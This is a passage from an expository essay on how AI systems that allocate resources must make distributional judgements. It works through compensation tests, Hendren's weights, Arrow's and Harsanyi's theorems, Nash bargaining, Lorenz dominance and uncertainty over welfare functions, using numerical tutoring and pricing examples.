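Hicks replied in 1941 that if a society always followed the test, everyone would probably benefit in the long run, because the losers from one change would be among the winners from another. The economist Ian Little objected that nothing guarantees this. Hicks's argument is plausible if gains and losses fall on people roughly at random, but a system that uses the same rule every time may keep favouring the same people. If the change in the example happened 50 times, the richer person would have 106,000 dollars and the poorer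 person 5,000.

Kaldor and Scitovsky defended the compensation test more modestly, as a way to show which options are economically possible. Policymakers would then choose among those options using their own values. On this view the test provides useful information, but policymakers still have to make the distributional judgement. An AI system that acts directly on the total gives them no opportunity to do so.

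### Efficiency first, redistribution through taxes

The best case for ignoring distribution in a particular decision is that someone else can deal with it better. In 1971 the American economist Arnold Harberger proposed, as a convention for the profession, that analysts should normally add up costs and benefits without regard to who receives them. He later warned that distributional weights could justify a great deal of waste. With logarithmic utility, for example, a project that takes 100 dollars from the person with 100,000 dollars raises total utility even if only 11 dollars reach the person with 10,000 and the other 89 are lost. A government that can transfer money with less waste should do that instead.

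Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell developed the point for legal rules in 1994, and their argument extends easily to prices. Suppose a company's pricing system gives poorer customers a discount, which shrinks by 50 dollars for every extra 1,000 dollars they earn. The discount reduces their reward for earning more, just as a 5 per cent income tax would. It also distorts what people buy, because two people who value a product equally face different prices for it. A government could replace the discount with a tax and a grant that have the same effect on each person's budget. Incentives to work would stay the same, but purchases would no longer be distorted, and the resulting gain could make everyone better off.

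This is a serious argument against building redistribution into every algorithm. But it compares two ways of achieving the same redistribution, so it does not show that distribution can be ignored. If the company drops the discount and the government leaves taxes unchanged, poorer customers are worse off and nobody compensates them.

The argument also depends on a tax that can move money from the winners to the losers. An income tax cannot do this when a winner and a loser earn the same amount. It also works poorly when the loss is something like a missed diagnosis, because the victim may not regard any payment as adequate.

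Compensation is even harder when the winners and losers live in different countries. Suppose a company uses an AI system to replace customer support workers abroad, and its shareholders and customers at home gain more than the workers lose. The workers' government can pay them but cannot tax most of the winners, while the company's home government can tax the winners but has no ordinary means of paying the workers. Until the two countries agree on a transfer, an efficiency-first rule cannot rely on the tax system to pass some of the gains to the workers.

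### Hendren's weights

Even within one country, people change how much they earn when taxes change, so moving a dollar from one person to another rarely costs the government exactly a dollar. Kaldor and Hicks knew this, and Hicks wrote that an economist must take any lost production into account. Hendren's weights are one way to do this.

He starts with a small tax cut worth one dollar to people who earn about y. They value it at roughly a dollar, even if they adjust their earnings in response. But the adjustment changes how much tax the government collects, so the cost of the tax cut is

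g(y) = 1 + FE(y),

where FE(y) is the revenue the government loses because people behave differently, and is negative if it gains revenue. Hendren then multiplies each person's gain or loss from a policy by g(y) and averages the results. For small changes, and if the costs of transfers are about the same before and after the policy, a positive average means that an adjustment to taxes could let the winners compensate the losers. If the average is negative, the government could use taxes to give everyone something better than the policy.

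Hendren uses United States tax returns for 2012 and existing estimates of how people respond to taxes, and finds that g falls from about 1.15 at the bottom of the income distribution to about 0.65 at the top. Giving low earners a dollar through a tax credit costs the government more than a dollar because some people adjust their earnings to get more of the credit. Giving high earners a dollar through a tax cut costs less than a dollar because they respond by earning more, which lets the government recover some of the money.

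Suppose the two people in the earlier example were at the ends of this range. The change would then score 120 × 0.65 − 100 × 1.15, or −37, and fail, because the government already has a better way to move money from the poorer person to the richer one. If it took 100 dollars from the poorer person through the tax system, it would save 115 dollars, enough for a tax cut worth about 177 dollars to the richer person. A policy that turns the same loss into a gain of only 120 dollars is inefficient even by the standard Kaldor and Hicks intended.

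The weights can substantially change familiar statistics. Hendren estimates that adjusting for the rise in inequality reduces measured US economic growth by 15 to 20 per cent.

These weights answer the objection that transfers are costly, but they do not measure how much money matters to people. If the richer person gained 180 dollars instead of 120, the change would pass, although under logarithmic utility the poorer person would still lose more than five times as much utility as the richer person gained. Hendren also accepts that a policy can be efficient in this sense without being desirable if the losers are never compensated.

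Economists call g the "inverse-optimum" weights because they are the welfare weights that would make the existing tax schedule optimal. Using them as ethical weights therefore means endorsing the distributional judgement implicit in American taxes in 2012. Using them only to measure efficiency avoids that endorsement, but requires a tax system that covers both winners and losers. For the support workers abroad, there is no single tax schedule from which to calculate the weights.

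### Systems that maximise willingness to pay or revenue

Suppose an AI system has to divide 100 hours of tutoring between two pupils who benefit equally, each with utility √x from x hours. One family has an income of 100,000 dollars and the other has 10,000. If utility from money is logarithmic and the benefits are small relative to income, the richer family will pay ten times as much for the same benefit. The system maximises total willingness to pay by maximising

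10√x + √(100 − x),

where x is the richer pupil's hours. The answer is 99 hours for the richer pupil and one for the poorer. The plain sum of the pupils' utilities would give each of them 50.

The families' bids already contain the weight of ten, so this happens even if nobody writes it into the code. Hendren's weights would barely change the result. Even with the families at the two ends of his range, the richer pupil would still get 97 hours.

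A defender of the efficiency-first rule can reasonably answer this example by supposing that each family started with 50 hours and could sell some. The poorer family would sell most of its hours, because it would prefer the money, and the richer family would gladly buy them. Both would be better off than under the equal split. The hours would end up divided much as before, but the poorer family would have the money. A system that awards the hours to the higher bidder, and keeps the payment or charges nothing, has also decided who owned the hours to begin with.

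Maximising revenue is a different objective, and it can also fail the efficiency test. Suppose a piece of software costs nothing to copy, one customer would pay up to 1,000 dollars for it, and five others would pay up to 150 dollars each. If the seller must charge everyone the same price, a price of 1,000 dollars brings in 1,000 dollars, while a price of 150 dollars brings in only 900. A system that maximises revenue therefore sets the higher price and excludes five people it could serve at no cost. If it can charge each customer the most they would pay, it will serve all six, but the seller takes the whole gain of 1,750 dollars. In both cases, revenue leaves out any benefit that customers keep for themselves and any harm to people who are not customers.

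A developer who wants to leave distribution to the tax system therefore needs more than a general appeal to efficiency. The case for leaving it there is strongest for an ordinary product sold within one country, where prices reflect costs and the government taxes those who profit and supports those who lose. The case is weak for a system that allocates school places or hospital appointments by willingness to pay, because a later cash transfer may not replace what the losers missed. It is weaker still if nobody intends to make the transfer.

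## Can axioms pick the function, so that nobody has to?

A designer who cannot leave distribution to an efficiency test or to the tax system might try to derive a social welfare function from principles that nearly everyone accepts, which economists call axioms. The designer would list a few axioms and find the functions that satisfy them all. If only one function did, and nobody could reasonably reject any of the axioms, the designer could use that function without making a distributional judgement.

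### Arrow's theorem

The most famous result of this kind is negative. Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns rules that turn everyone's rankings of the options into one complete and consistent ranking for the group. He asked for four properties:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every pattern of rankings that people might hold.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
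- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
- **No dictator:** there is nobody whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others prefer.

If there are at least two people and three options, no rule has all four. Majority voting fails because majority preferences can form a cycle. If three people rank the options x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y, two prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x.

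Arrow's rule uses only people's rankings, which don't show who is worse off. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, imagine three selfish people sharing a cake. The first always gets less than a third, and the other two split the rest equally. Those two prefer whichever division gives the first person less, so majority voting recommends cutting the smallest share further. The rankings would be the same if the first person always had the largest share, so rankings alone can't distinguish the two cases.

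### What each kind of comparison allows

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proposed giving the rule more information. His rule starts from utility numbers, and the theorist specifies which facts about those numbers are meaningful. If two sets of numbers agree on those facts, the rule must rank the outcomes the same way for both.

Cardinal utilities, which measure the sizes of each person's gains, are not enough to escape Arrow's result. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that if nobody can compare those gains between people, Arrow's other conditions still lead to a dictator. Their proof shows that the rule must follow a weighted sum of utilities, at least where the sum is not tied. Suppose A and B both have a weight of one, and a change gives A 3 units while B loses 1. The sum rises by 2, so the rule ranks the change as an improvement. If an analyst records B's utility in units ten times finer,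 B loses 10 and the sum falls by 7, which reverses the ranking. Without interpersonal comparisons the two sets of numbers mean the same thing, so the ranking must not change, and the only way to guarantee that is to give one person all the weight.

If gains are comparable but levels are not, we can say that A gains more than B loses, but not that A is worse off than B. Two mild axioms, weak Pareto and anonymity, are then enough to produce the plain sum. Anonymity requires that the ranking stay the same when people swap places. The proof is short and can be illustrated with (7, 2) and (4, 5), which have the same total.

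1. By anonymity, put each pair in ascending order, which gives (2, 7) and (4, 5).
2. Since levels mean nothing, subtract 2 from the first person's utility in both outcomes and 5 from the second person's. This leaves (0, 2) and (2, 0).
3. Reorder again. Both pairs are now (0, 2), so the original outcomes must be equally good.

The same steps show that any two outcomes with equal totals tie, and weak Pareto then ranks a higher total above a lower one. An egalitarian would object to the second step, because the subtraction erases the fact that one outcome left somebody at 2 while the other left nobody below 4. This step is valid under the axioms only because the theorist has already declared levels meaningless.

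If levels are comparable but gains are not, the rule cannot weigh the size of one person's gain against the size of another's loss. A move from (1, 10) to (2, 5) gives A one unit and takes five from B. Relabelling the levels 1, 2, 5 and 10 as 1, 8, 9 and 10 keeps their order, but now A gains seven and B loses one. The rule must make the same choice under both labellings, so the choice cannot depend on these sizes. It can still depend on positions, such as who is worst off. For three or more people, d'Aspremont and Gevers show that a few further conditions leave only leximin and its mirror image, which gives priority to the best-off. A very weak equity condition then excludes the mirror image. It requires only that, in at least one conflict between two people, the outcome with the smaller gap between them is at least as good as the other.

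But leximin sides with the worst-off person in every conflict, however little that person gains and however much others lose. Priority in one conflict extends to all of them because there is no information about the size of gains. Nobody has given an ethical argument for making that priority absolute.

| What people can compare | Example | Functions that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | None, unless one person is a dictator |
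| Gains | "A gains more than B loses" | The sum |
| Levels | "A is worse off than B" | Leximin or its mirror image |
| Gains and levels | Both of the above | The sum, leximin, and sums whose weights depend on rank |
| Ratios | "A is twice as well off as B" | All of these, and the whole family with inequality aversion e |

The other axioms vary a little from row to row, but overall, no function is acceptable without comparisons, roughly one is acceptable with one kind of comparison, and infinitely many are acceptable with rich comparisons. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), which applies this theory to controlling systems shared by many agents, also treats the available comparisons as an input separate from the axioms.

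That input is partly a matter of choice. A hospital allocator that measures outcomes in years of life has a common unit and a true zero, so the last row applies and the designer still has to choose e. The designer has also decided to treat a year as worth the same to every patient. d'Aspremont and Gevers accept that somebody must select comparable utilities before anyone can apply the theory, and that thoroughly rational observers can disagree completely about them. They conclude that the theory helps people see which value judgements are compatible, but "cannot prescribe any complete ready-made recipe".

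### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi reached a weighted sum another way, from choices under risk. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown how to derive cardinal utilities from a person's preferences among lotteries. If Ann is indifferent between a flat and a coin toss between a house and a caravan, the flat's utility is halfway between the other two. If her preferences meet some consistency conditions, she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.

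Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, that a social planner does so too, and that the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. It follows that the planner's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant. Under these assumptions, the planner's score for a lottery can depend only on people's expected utilities. A coin toss between two outcomes gives each person an expected utility midway between their utilities in those outcomes. The planner's score for the toss must also be midway between the scores for the two outcomes, and only a weighted sum ensures this in every case. Under the Nash product, for example, (9, 1) and (1, 9) each score 9, so a coin toss between them should also score 9, but it scores 25 because each person's expected utility is 5.

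*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if a planner only nearly respects unanimous preferences, the planner's utility is still close to a weighted sum.

However, the theorem does not supply the weights. Under Harsanyi's original assumptions they could even be zero or negative, and making them positive requires a stronger Pareto condition. The theorem also does not fix the scale of each person's utility, because rescaled numbers describe the same choices among lotteries. Equal weights are therefore undefined, as they were for the two pupils.

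Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, object that applied economists cite Harsanyi when they average utilities over a population, although his weights need bear no relation to the size of each group. In the paper's example, two equally large groups face policies a and b, and b is worth zero to everyone. Policy a gives a utility of 1 to 90 per cent of the first group and −1 to the rest. In the second group, 30 per cent get 1 and 70 per cent get −1. The group averages are 0.8 and −0.4, which sum to 0.4, so a wins. But if preferences in the second group are three times as intense, its average is −1.2, the sum is −0.4, and b wins. Nobody would choose differently in the two cases, so no data on choices could show which is right. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey write that the scale is "entirely at the discretion of the social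 planner or analyst".

They also argue that averages can hide who loses, and defend using the median instead. Under the median rule, a change passes if the median gain is positive, whereas the money version of the compensation test adds up people's gains and losses. Nobody has to compare utilities to apply the median rule. But the median violates Harsanyi's Pareto condition, so Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey justify it with a different theory, which combines people's choices instead of their utilities. In the example, the planner would choose policy a with 60 per cent probability, because 60 per cent of people prefer it.

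This rule also contains distributional judgements. Someone has to set each group's weight and decide whether to use the median or another point in the distribution. The median is also unaffected by how much the minority loses, so a policy that gives 51 people a penny each and ruins the other 49 would pass.

Developers of AI systems have begun to rely on Harsanyi too. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that score well on a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of outputs. The paper cites Harsanyi's theorem as a reason to learn a reward that adds up users' utilities. It acknowledges in a footnote that its utilities are defined over outcomes that are certain, whereas Harsanyi's are defined over lotteries. The difference matters because the lotteries gave each person's utilities their cardinal meaning.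 Adding the utilities with equal weights also requires treating users symmetrically, which presupposes a common scale.

A planner can also reject the assumption that society should rank lotteries by expected utility. Suppose a planner can distribute units of benefit between twins in three ways.

| Plan | Lower of the twins' expected utilities | Expected utility of the worse-off twin | Average of the two |
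|---|---|---|---|
| One particular twin gets a unit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A coin decides which twin gets a unit | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| A coin decides whether both get a unit or neither does | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The expected total is 1 under every plan, so the sum ranks them equally. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that tossing a coin for the unit is fairer than giving it to one twin. The philosopher John Broome added that it would be better still if both twins got the same outcome. The last column, which follows a proposal by Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler, ranks the plans in that order. Harsanyi's planner cannot agree, because a coin toss between two equally good outcomes cannot be better than either of them. Someone who accepts his theorem therefore has to give up a common view about fairness.

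### Behind the veil of ignorance

Harsanyi had already offered a separate argument in 1953. In it, a person chooses between societies without knowing who they will be, but with an equal chance of being anyone. A rational chooser would maximise expected utility, which here is the average of everyone's utilities. Given a choice between utilities of (10, 10) and (25, 1), they would take the second, because its average is 13 rather than 10.

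Rawls used a similar thought experiment in 1971, the veil of ignorance, and arrived at maximin. He denied that people behind the veil would have any basis for assigning probabilities to the positions they might occupy. Since they would have to live with the result, he thought they should protect themselves against the worst position, and would choose (10, 10). Harsanyi replied that anyone who always guarded against the worst possibility could never cross a street.

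Harsanyi and Rawls also differed on how welfare can be compared between people. According to *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), Harsanyi assumed cardinal utilities that are comparable between people, while Rawls assumed that only levels of welfare are comparable. These assumptions match the rows of the earlier table that lead to the sum and to leximin, respectively, so part of their disagreement precedes any reasoning behind a veil of ignorance.

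The rest depends on attitudes to risk. Suppose the numbers in (10, 10) and (25, 1) measure income, and the chooser's utility is the logarithm of income. The expected utility is then about 2.3 for the equal society and 1.6 for the unequal one, so even Harsanyi's chooser prefers equality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a very risk-averse chooser can come arbitrarily close to maximin. Risk aversion behind the veil therefore plays the same role as inequality aversion in the social welfare function, and someone has to choose how much of it to assume. Experiments can show how people choose behind a veil, but not whether their willingness to gamble with their own lives is a good guide to imposing losses on others. Participants in Cooper and colleagues' study treated gambling with their own lives differently from imposing losses on others.

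The chooser must also compare being Ann, with Ann's tastes, to being Bob, with Bob's tastes. Harsanyi thought that people stripped of their personal characteristics would have the same fundamental preferences and therefore agree on such comparisons. d'Aspremont and Gevers call this shared preference a "Holy Grail" and leave readers to decide whether it exists.

In an early application to machine learning, the designer still has to set two values after axioms have narrowed the choice of function. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) scores a predictive model by the expected utility of a randomly chosen, risk-averse person who is subject to its decisions. One model in the paper's example gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. The paper's measure favours the second model, whereas maximin would favour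 the first because its worst-off person gets 0.02 more. The axioms narrow the possible functions to a family with one parameter, 1 − e in the notation used here. The designer sets that parameter and the minimum score a model must reach. In the paper's experiments, more risk aversion and a higher minimum both made predictions less accurate.

### Nash bargaining

The Nash product is the best candidate for a rule that needs no interpersonal comparisons. John Nash proposed it in 1950 for people who must agree on an outcome and who each know what they will get if talks fail, which economists call the disagreement point. The rule multiplies together each person's gain in utility over the disagreement point. As in the tutoring example, changing anyone's units leaves the ranking unchanged. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove a converse. Once the disagreement point is set at zero, any continuous rule that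 respects the Pareto principle and does not depend on anyone's units is a Nash product, possibly with weights, and the weights are equal if the rule is also anonymous.

The disagreement point then determines much of the result. In the tutoring example, where two pupils divide 100 hours, the product gives A 50 hours if both pupils get nothing when talks fail. Suppose instead that A is guaranteed a utility of 10, which takes 25 hours. The rule now maximises

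(2√x − 10) × √(100 − x),

and the answer is about 71 hours for A. If B alone had a guarantee of 25 hours, A would get about 29, and if both had one, the answer would be 50 again. With real negotiators, the disagreement point may reflect law, wealth or the ability to make threats. An AI system that divides tutoring may involve no negotiation at all, so its designer has to decide what each pupil is entitled to as a fallback. The rule also has nothing to say about options that leave someone below the fallback. If A has the guarantee, it cannot assess the maximin split of 20 hours for A and 80 for B.

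Even when nobody disputes the fallback, the Nash product contains a judgement about trade-offs. A small percentage increase in one person's gain exactly offsets the same percentage decrease in another's. Suppose a rich person and a poor person must divide 100 dollars, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The poor person has only 10 dollars, and utility is the logarithm of wealth. The rich person has so much that each extra dollar is worth practically the same as the last. Maximising the Nash product gives the poor person about 34 dollars and the rich person 66. Maximising the sum of their utilities would give all 100 to the poor person, because each dollar does that person far more good. The Nash solution doesn't depend on the units in which each person's utility is measured, so it can't reflect how much more the poor person needs the money.

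### Scaling every utility from 0 to 1

Another way to avoid choosing units is to score each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1, then add up the scores. Economists call this relative utilitarianism. In the tutoring example, A's utility runs from 0 to 20 and B's from 0 to 10. Scaling both from 0 to 1 removes the assumption that A gets twice as much from each hour, and the answer is 50 hours each.

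But the scale now depends on which options are available. Suppose the school decides that A may have at most 64 hours. The 50–50 split is still possible, and the new limit rules out only options that the system would not have chosen. Yet A's utility now runs from 0 to 16, and B's runs from 6 to 10 because B is certain of at least 36 hours. After rescaling, the system maximises

√x / 8 + (√(100 − x) − 6) / 4,

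and gives A only 20 hours. A limit that A never reached has cost A 30 hours, because it narrowed the range of B's utility and so made each unit of that range count for more.

Arrow similarly objected that adding an option everyone considers the worst can change which option comes first. One reply is to scale utilities from the worst imaginable outcome to the best, so that the scale doesn't depend on which options are available. Somebody then has to decide what those outcomes are, and whether reaching them matters equally to everyone. Without such a fixed range, the scaling treats a person choosing between two flavours of ice cream as having as much at stake as a person choosing between food and hunger.

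According to *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026), the weighted sum in Harsanyi's theorem, the Nash product and relative utilitarianism are all sums of comparable utilities, and differ only in the unit each implicitly uses. On this account, anyone who chooses among the three is choosing how to compare utility between people, even if they don't describe it that way.

### An AI government derived from axioms

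Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, use this theory to define the objective of an AI system that would make public decisions such as setting tax rates. The system uses a model to predict how each action is likely to change society, asks a sample of people to report their utilities in the predicted states, and combines the reports into a measure of social welfare. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call the system aligned if it always takes actions that maximise expected future welfare, with later welfare counting for less.

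To obtain the measure, they require the rule to work for all utilities, satisfy weak Pareto, treat people anonymously, ignore irrelevant alternatives and use only meaningful comparisons. With some "small technical assumptions", they conclude that social welfare is a power mean, whose parameter q selects the average (q = 1), the Nash product (q = 0), the minimum (q = −∞) or something in between. This is the same family as the one with inequality aversion e, where q = 1 − e.

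The distributional judgement enters when someone chooses q. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's table matches values of q with assumptions about comparability: comparable gains require the average, comparable levels require the minimum or maximum, and comparable ratios allow any value. They describe the question of which comparisons are meaningful as philosophical and outside their paper's scope. Their main theorem shows that, for every finite q, a policy can come as close as desired to the best achievable welfare if the model of society is accurate enough. The theorem therefore doesn't determine q, and systems with q = 1 and q = 0 would both count as aligned even though they would choose differently between (10, 10) and (25, 1).

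The extra assumptions also contain a judgement. If gains and levels are comparable, a sum that gives the worst-off person, the next and the best-off weights of 3, 2 and 1 meets all five requirements, but it is not a power mean. Excluding it takes a further condition, such as Heidari and colleagues' axiom that people unaffected by a choice should have no influence on it. That condition rules out the view of egalitarians who object to inequality itself.

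Berdoz and Wattenhofer leave maximin out of their guarantees because a random sample can miss the worst-off person. For a sample of n people from a population of N, the probability of this is up to 1 − n/N, which is 99.9 per cent for a sample of 1,000 from a million. The average is much easier to estimate, so a designer who wanted the strongest guarantee from the fewest reports would have a practical reason to prefer it. But ease of estimation is not evidence about how much the worst-off should count.

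They doubt that such a system could serve as the main tool for social decisions, because no available model of society is likely to be accurate enough. They suggest using their method as a safeguard instead, to block any action by another AI system that might lead to a state from which even the best policy could not achieve a minimum level of future welfare. Someone must still choose q and also set the minimum. If welfare is measured as an average, a state can meet the minimum even though a few people in it are very badly off.

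Even with axioms, therefore, someone still has to make the distributional judgement, by choosing which comparisons to allow, the units, the weights, the attitude to risk or the disagreement point. Axioms can still be useful, because a designer who has no idea whether e should be 0.3 or 2 may hold a firm view about whether a coin toss is fairer than favouritism, or whether the size of a gain should matter at all. The designer can then derive what that view commits them to, and may decide to give up an axiom rather than accept the resulting function.

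## Can an AI system act without a complete social welfare function?

An optimiser needs a score for every option, and axioms alone don't supply one. But a system might not need a complete ranking. It could act only where people agree that one outcome is better than another, and leave the remaining pairs unranked.

### Following only agreed rankings

Korinek and Balwit propose that, in practice, social alignment can rest on a partial ordering of outcomes, which is a consistent ranking with gaps. People may all prefer outcome X to both Y and Z, yet disagree about Y and Z. The partial ordering includes only the comparisons they agree on. Under Korinek and Balwit's definition, an AI system is socially aligned if its choices fit this ordering, and misaligned if it makes a choice that society generally agrees is worse.

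Agreement can rank more outcomes than the Pareto principle does, because people can agree about what society should do even when somebody loses. Almost everyone accepts that saving a life justifies a short delay for another person. Korinek and Balwit therefore relax the standard from universal to near-universal agreement, so that a few dissenters cannot block a ranking. They also expect larger groups to agree on less. A system that serves the whole world would then have fewer agreed rankings to follow than one that serves a single club.

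### Approximate comparisons between people

People can also agree about the weights themselves. Earlier writers had treated people's welfare as either fully comparable or not comparable at all, and Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, worked out the cases in between. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, recalls Sen's example of whether Nero gained more from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. Answering this doesn't require an exact scale. If Nero gained 100 units on his own scale and a million Romans each lost one unit on theirs, total welfare fell unless one of Nero's units was worth more than 10,000 of a Roman's.

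Sen replaces the single set of welfare weights with a range of acceptable ones. One outcome ranks above another only if its weighted sum is higher for every set of weights in the range.

In the tutoring example, suppose everyone accepts that B's utility counts between one and two times as much as A's. The best split gives A 80 of the 100 hours if B's weight is 1, and 50 if it is 2. The system can reject giving A 90 hours, because that scores lower than giving A 80 at every weight in the range. It can also reject giving A 30, which always scores lower than giving A 50. Splits between 50 and 80 hours stay open, because for any two of them, the one with more hours for A scores higher at a weight of 1 and lower at a weight of 2.

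Every split that used all the hours was efficient, so a rough comparison has narrowed the dispute considerably. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, shows more generally that even very weak assumptions about comparisons can pick out a fairly small part of the frontier. He argues that many public decisions, such as whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague, need no more than this.

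Still, choosing the range is itself a distributional judgement. Maximin would give A 20 hours, which corresponds to a weight of 4 for B, so a range of 1 to 2 excludes it. Suppose that 98 of 100 people put B's weight between 1 and 2, one says 0.5 and one says 4. A system that must respect all 100 views could give A anywhere from 20 to 94 hours, but one that may ignore the two outliers would have to give A between 50 and 80. Whoever decides whether the system may ignore them therefore decides whether B could get as little as 6 hours or is guaranteed at least 20.

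Pivato points out that a gap in the ranking can have two explanations. There may be a true comparison between A and B that nobody knows, in which case better evidence could narrow the range. Or there may be no true comparison, in which case no amount of data about the pupils would help.

### Lorenz dominance

People who agree on how to measure utility may still disagree about inequality aversion. Lorenz dominance identifies the comparisons they can agree on anyway, by adding up utilities from the worst-off person upwards and comparing the running totals. The distribution (8, 12) dominates (5, 15) because its running totals are 8 and 20, against 5 and 20. Neither of (10, 10) and (25, 1) dominates the other, because the first has the higher minimum and the second has the higher total.

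*Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (2013) describes Lorenz dominance as the smallest consistent ranking that respects both the Pareto principle and the transfer principle, under which moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement as long as the gap between them narrows. *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (2021) explains that concave social welfare functions, which give extra utility less weight the better off its recipient is, all order outcomes in line with Lorenz dominance. If one outcome dominates another, no function in the family from the sum to the minimum ranks the dominated outcome higher.

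The test keeps every split that gives A between 20 and 80 hours. Below 20, giving A more hours raises both the lower of the two pupils' utilities and their total, while above 80 it reduces both. If both pupils benefited equally from each hour, the even split would dominate all the others.

*Two-sided fairness* applies a dominance test to systems that rank items for users, where users want useful results and the people behind the items want exposure. It defines a ranking as fair if no other ranking dominates it for users and items jointly. In one illustration, three quite different rankings pass. One serves users better overall but distributes exposure less equally. The other two distribute exposure similarly but differ in how they treat worse-off users. The designer chooses among such rankings by setting parameters.

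The type of function also affects which undominated options a system can choose. *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) points out that the additive functions used in the earlier work cannot produce every undominated ranking, and instead uses functions whose weights depend on where people rank from worst off to best off. Ruling out dominated options may also exclude very little in large problems. The 2013 paper gives a case where each extra unit for the worse-off person lowers the total by one, so no option dominates another, and the number of options grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

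### Acting under uncertainty about the function

A system must still act when the agreed rankings do not settle which option to choose. Suppose a designer is undecided between maximising the sum, which gives A 80 hours, and maximin, which gives A 20.

One method is to assign each function a probability of being right and maximise the expected score. With equal probabilities, A gets 50 hours. If the designer then multiplies every maximin score by three, maximin still ranks the splits in the same order, but A's share falls to 20 hours. Raising the probability of maximin from 50 to 75 per cent would have the same effect. The two functions have no natural common unit, so the designer has to decide how to weigh ethical theories against each other, as well as how to weigh one person's welfare against another's.

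A moral parliament replaces the scores with delegates. Each theory gets seats in proportion to how plausible it seems, and the delegates vote or bargain. Dale and Saad recommend developing and testing a parliamentary approach to AI alignment in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. Majority voting needs no exchange rate, but it ignores how much is at stake for each theory. If 51 delegates out of 100 support the sum, A gets 80 hours whatever the other 49 think. If 40 support the sum, 25 the Nash product and 35 maximin, an even split beats every alternative. The seats therefore work as weights. If the delegates bargain instead of voting, someone must also specify what happens when they fail to agree.

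Minimax regret requires no probabilities. For each split, the designer calculates how far it falls short of the best available score under each function, then picks the split whose largest shortfall is smallest. A gets 45 hours if shortfalls are measured in units of utility, and 36 if they are measured as percentages of the best score, which is how Kim and colleagues judge the policies in their portfolios. The designer also has to decide which functions to include, and a function that hardly anyone supports can affect the result as much as a popular one.

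| Method | What the designer assumes | Hours for A |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | Equal probabilities, scores as they stand | 50 |
| Expected score | Equal probabilities, maximin scores tripled | 20 |
| Moral parliament | Majority voting, 51 per cent of seats for the sum | 80 |
| Minimax regret | Shortfalls in units of utility | 45 |
| Minimax regret | Shortfalls in percentages | 36 |

### Eckersley's uncertain objectives

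*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) argues that systems making high-stakes decisions should not have a complete objective. The argument starts from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist, where appealing principles can together rank outcomes in a cycle.

A population whose members all have excellent lives could be changed in three steps, each of which looks acceptable. The first improves those lives slightly and adds a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living, and the result seems no worse. The second levels everyone to just above the newcomers' welfare, which somebody averse to inequality may consider at least as good if the newcomers are numerous enough. The third makes everyone a little better off. Accepting all three steps means ranking a huge population with lives barely worth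 living above the original one, and most people would reject that conclusion.

Eckersley suggests treating such cycles as evidence of uncertainty and offers two ways to represent it. In a partial ordering, the system leaves at least two steps of the cycle unranked, because if it left out only one, the others would together imply a ranking for it. The system can instead give each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking contradicts at least one step of the cycle, so the steps' probabilities of being contradicted must add up to at least 1. In a cycle of four steps, at least one step therefore has at least a 25 per cent chance of being contradicted.

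The theorems are sound, but they give less reason for uncertainty when the population is fixed. With two pupils, the Nash product respects the Pareto principle, treats both pupils alike, favours equality and ranks every split without a cycle. A complete ranking is therefore possible, though a designer may still be unsure whether to use this one because people disagree about the weights. Eckersley conjectures that other competing goals, such as freedom and knowledge, would produce similar impossibility results if theorists studied them as closely.

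Eckersley accepts that no way of acting on an uncertain objective is ideal. A system could do nothing, pick at random, look for a clearly better action or ask a person. One proposed rule is to take the action most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the next action's by some margin, and otherwise to ask. If the system learns the probabilities from many people's judgements, the choice of those people and of the margin affects who gains. The rule also ignores the size of mistakes, so the system can choose an action that has a 60 per cent chance of being slightly better and a 40 per cent chance of being far worse.

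### Rights and agreements instead of maximisation

Rights limit what a system may do to one person for the sake of others, however large the total gain. Korinek and Balwit treat rights as a way for society to express a partial ordering, since human rights and data-protection law guarantee certain entitlements and leave other choices open. If each pupil had a right to 30 hours, the system could give A anything from 30 to 70 hours, but it could not give A 80, no matter how much A would benefit.

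A system can respect everyone's right not to be harmed by refraining from harmful actions. Rights to a share of something scarce are harder to respect because they can conflict. If four pupils each have a right to 30 hours, respecting all four rights takes 120 hours. Even with only two pupils, somebody has to decide whether each has a right to 30 hours or to 10, and that decision limits how much one pupil can lose for the other's benefit.

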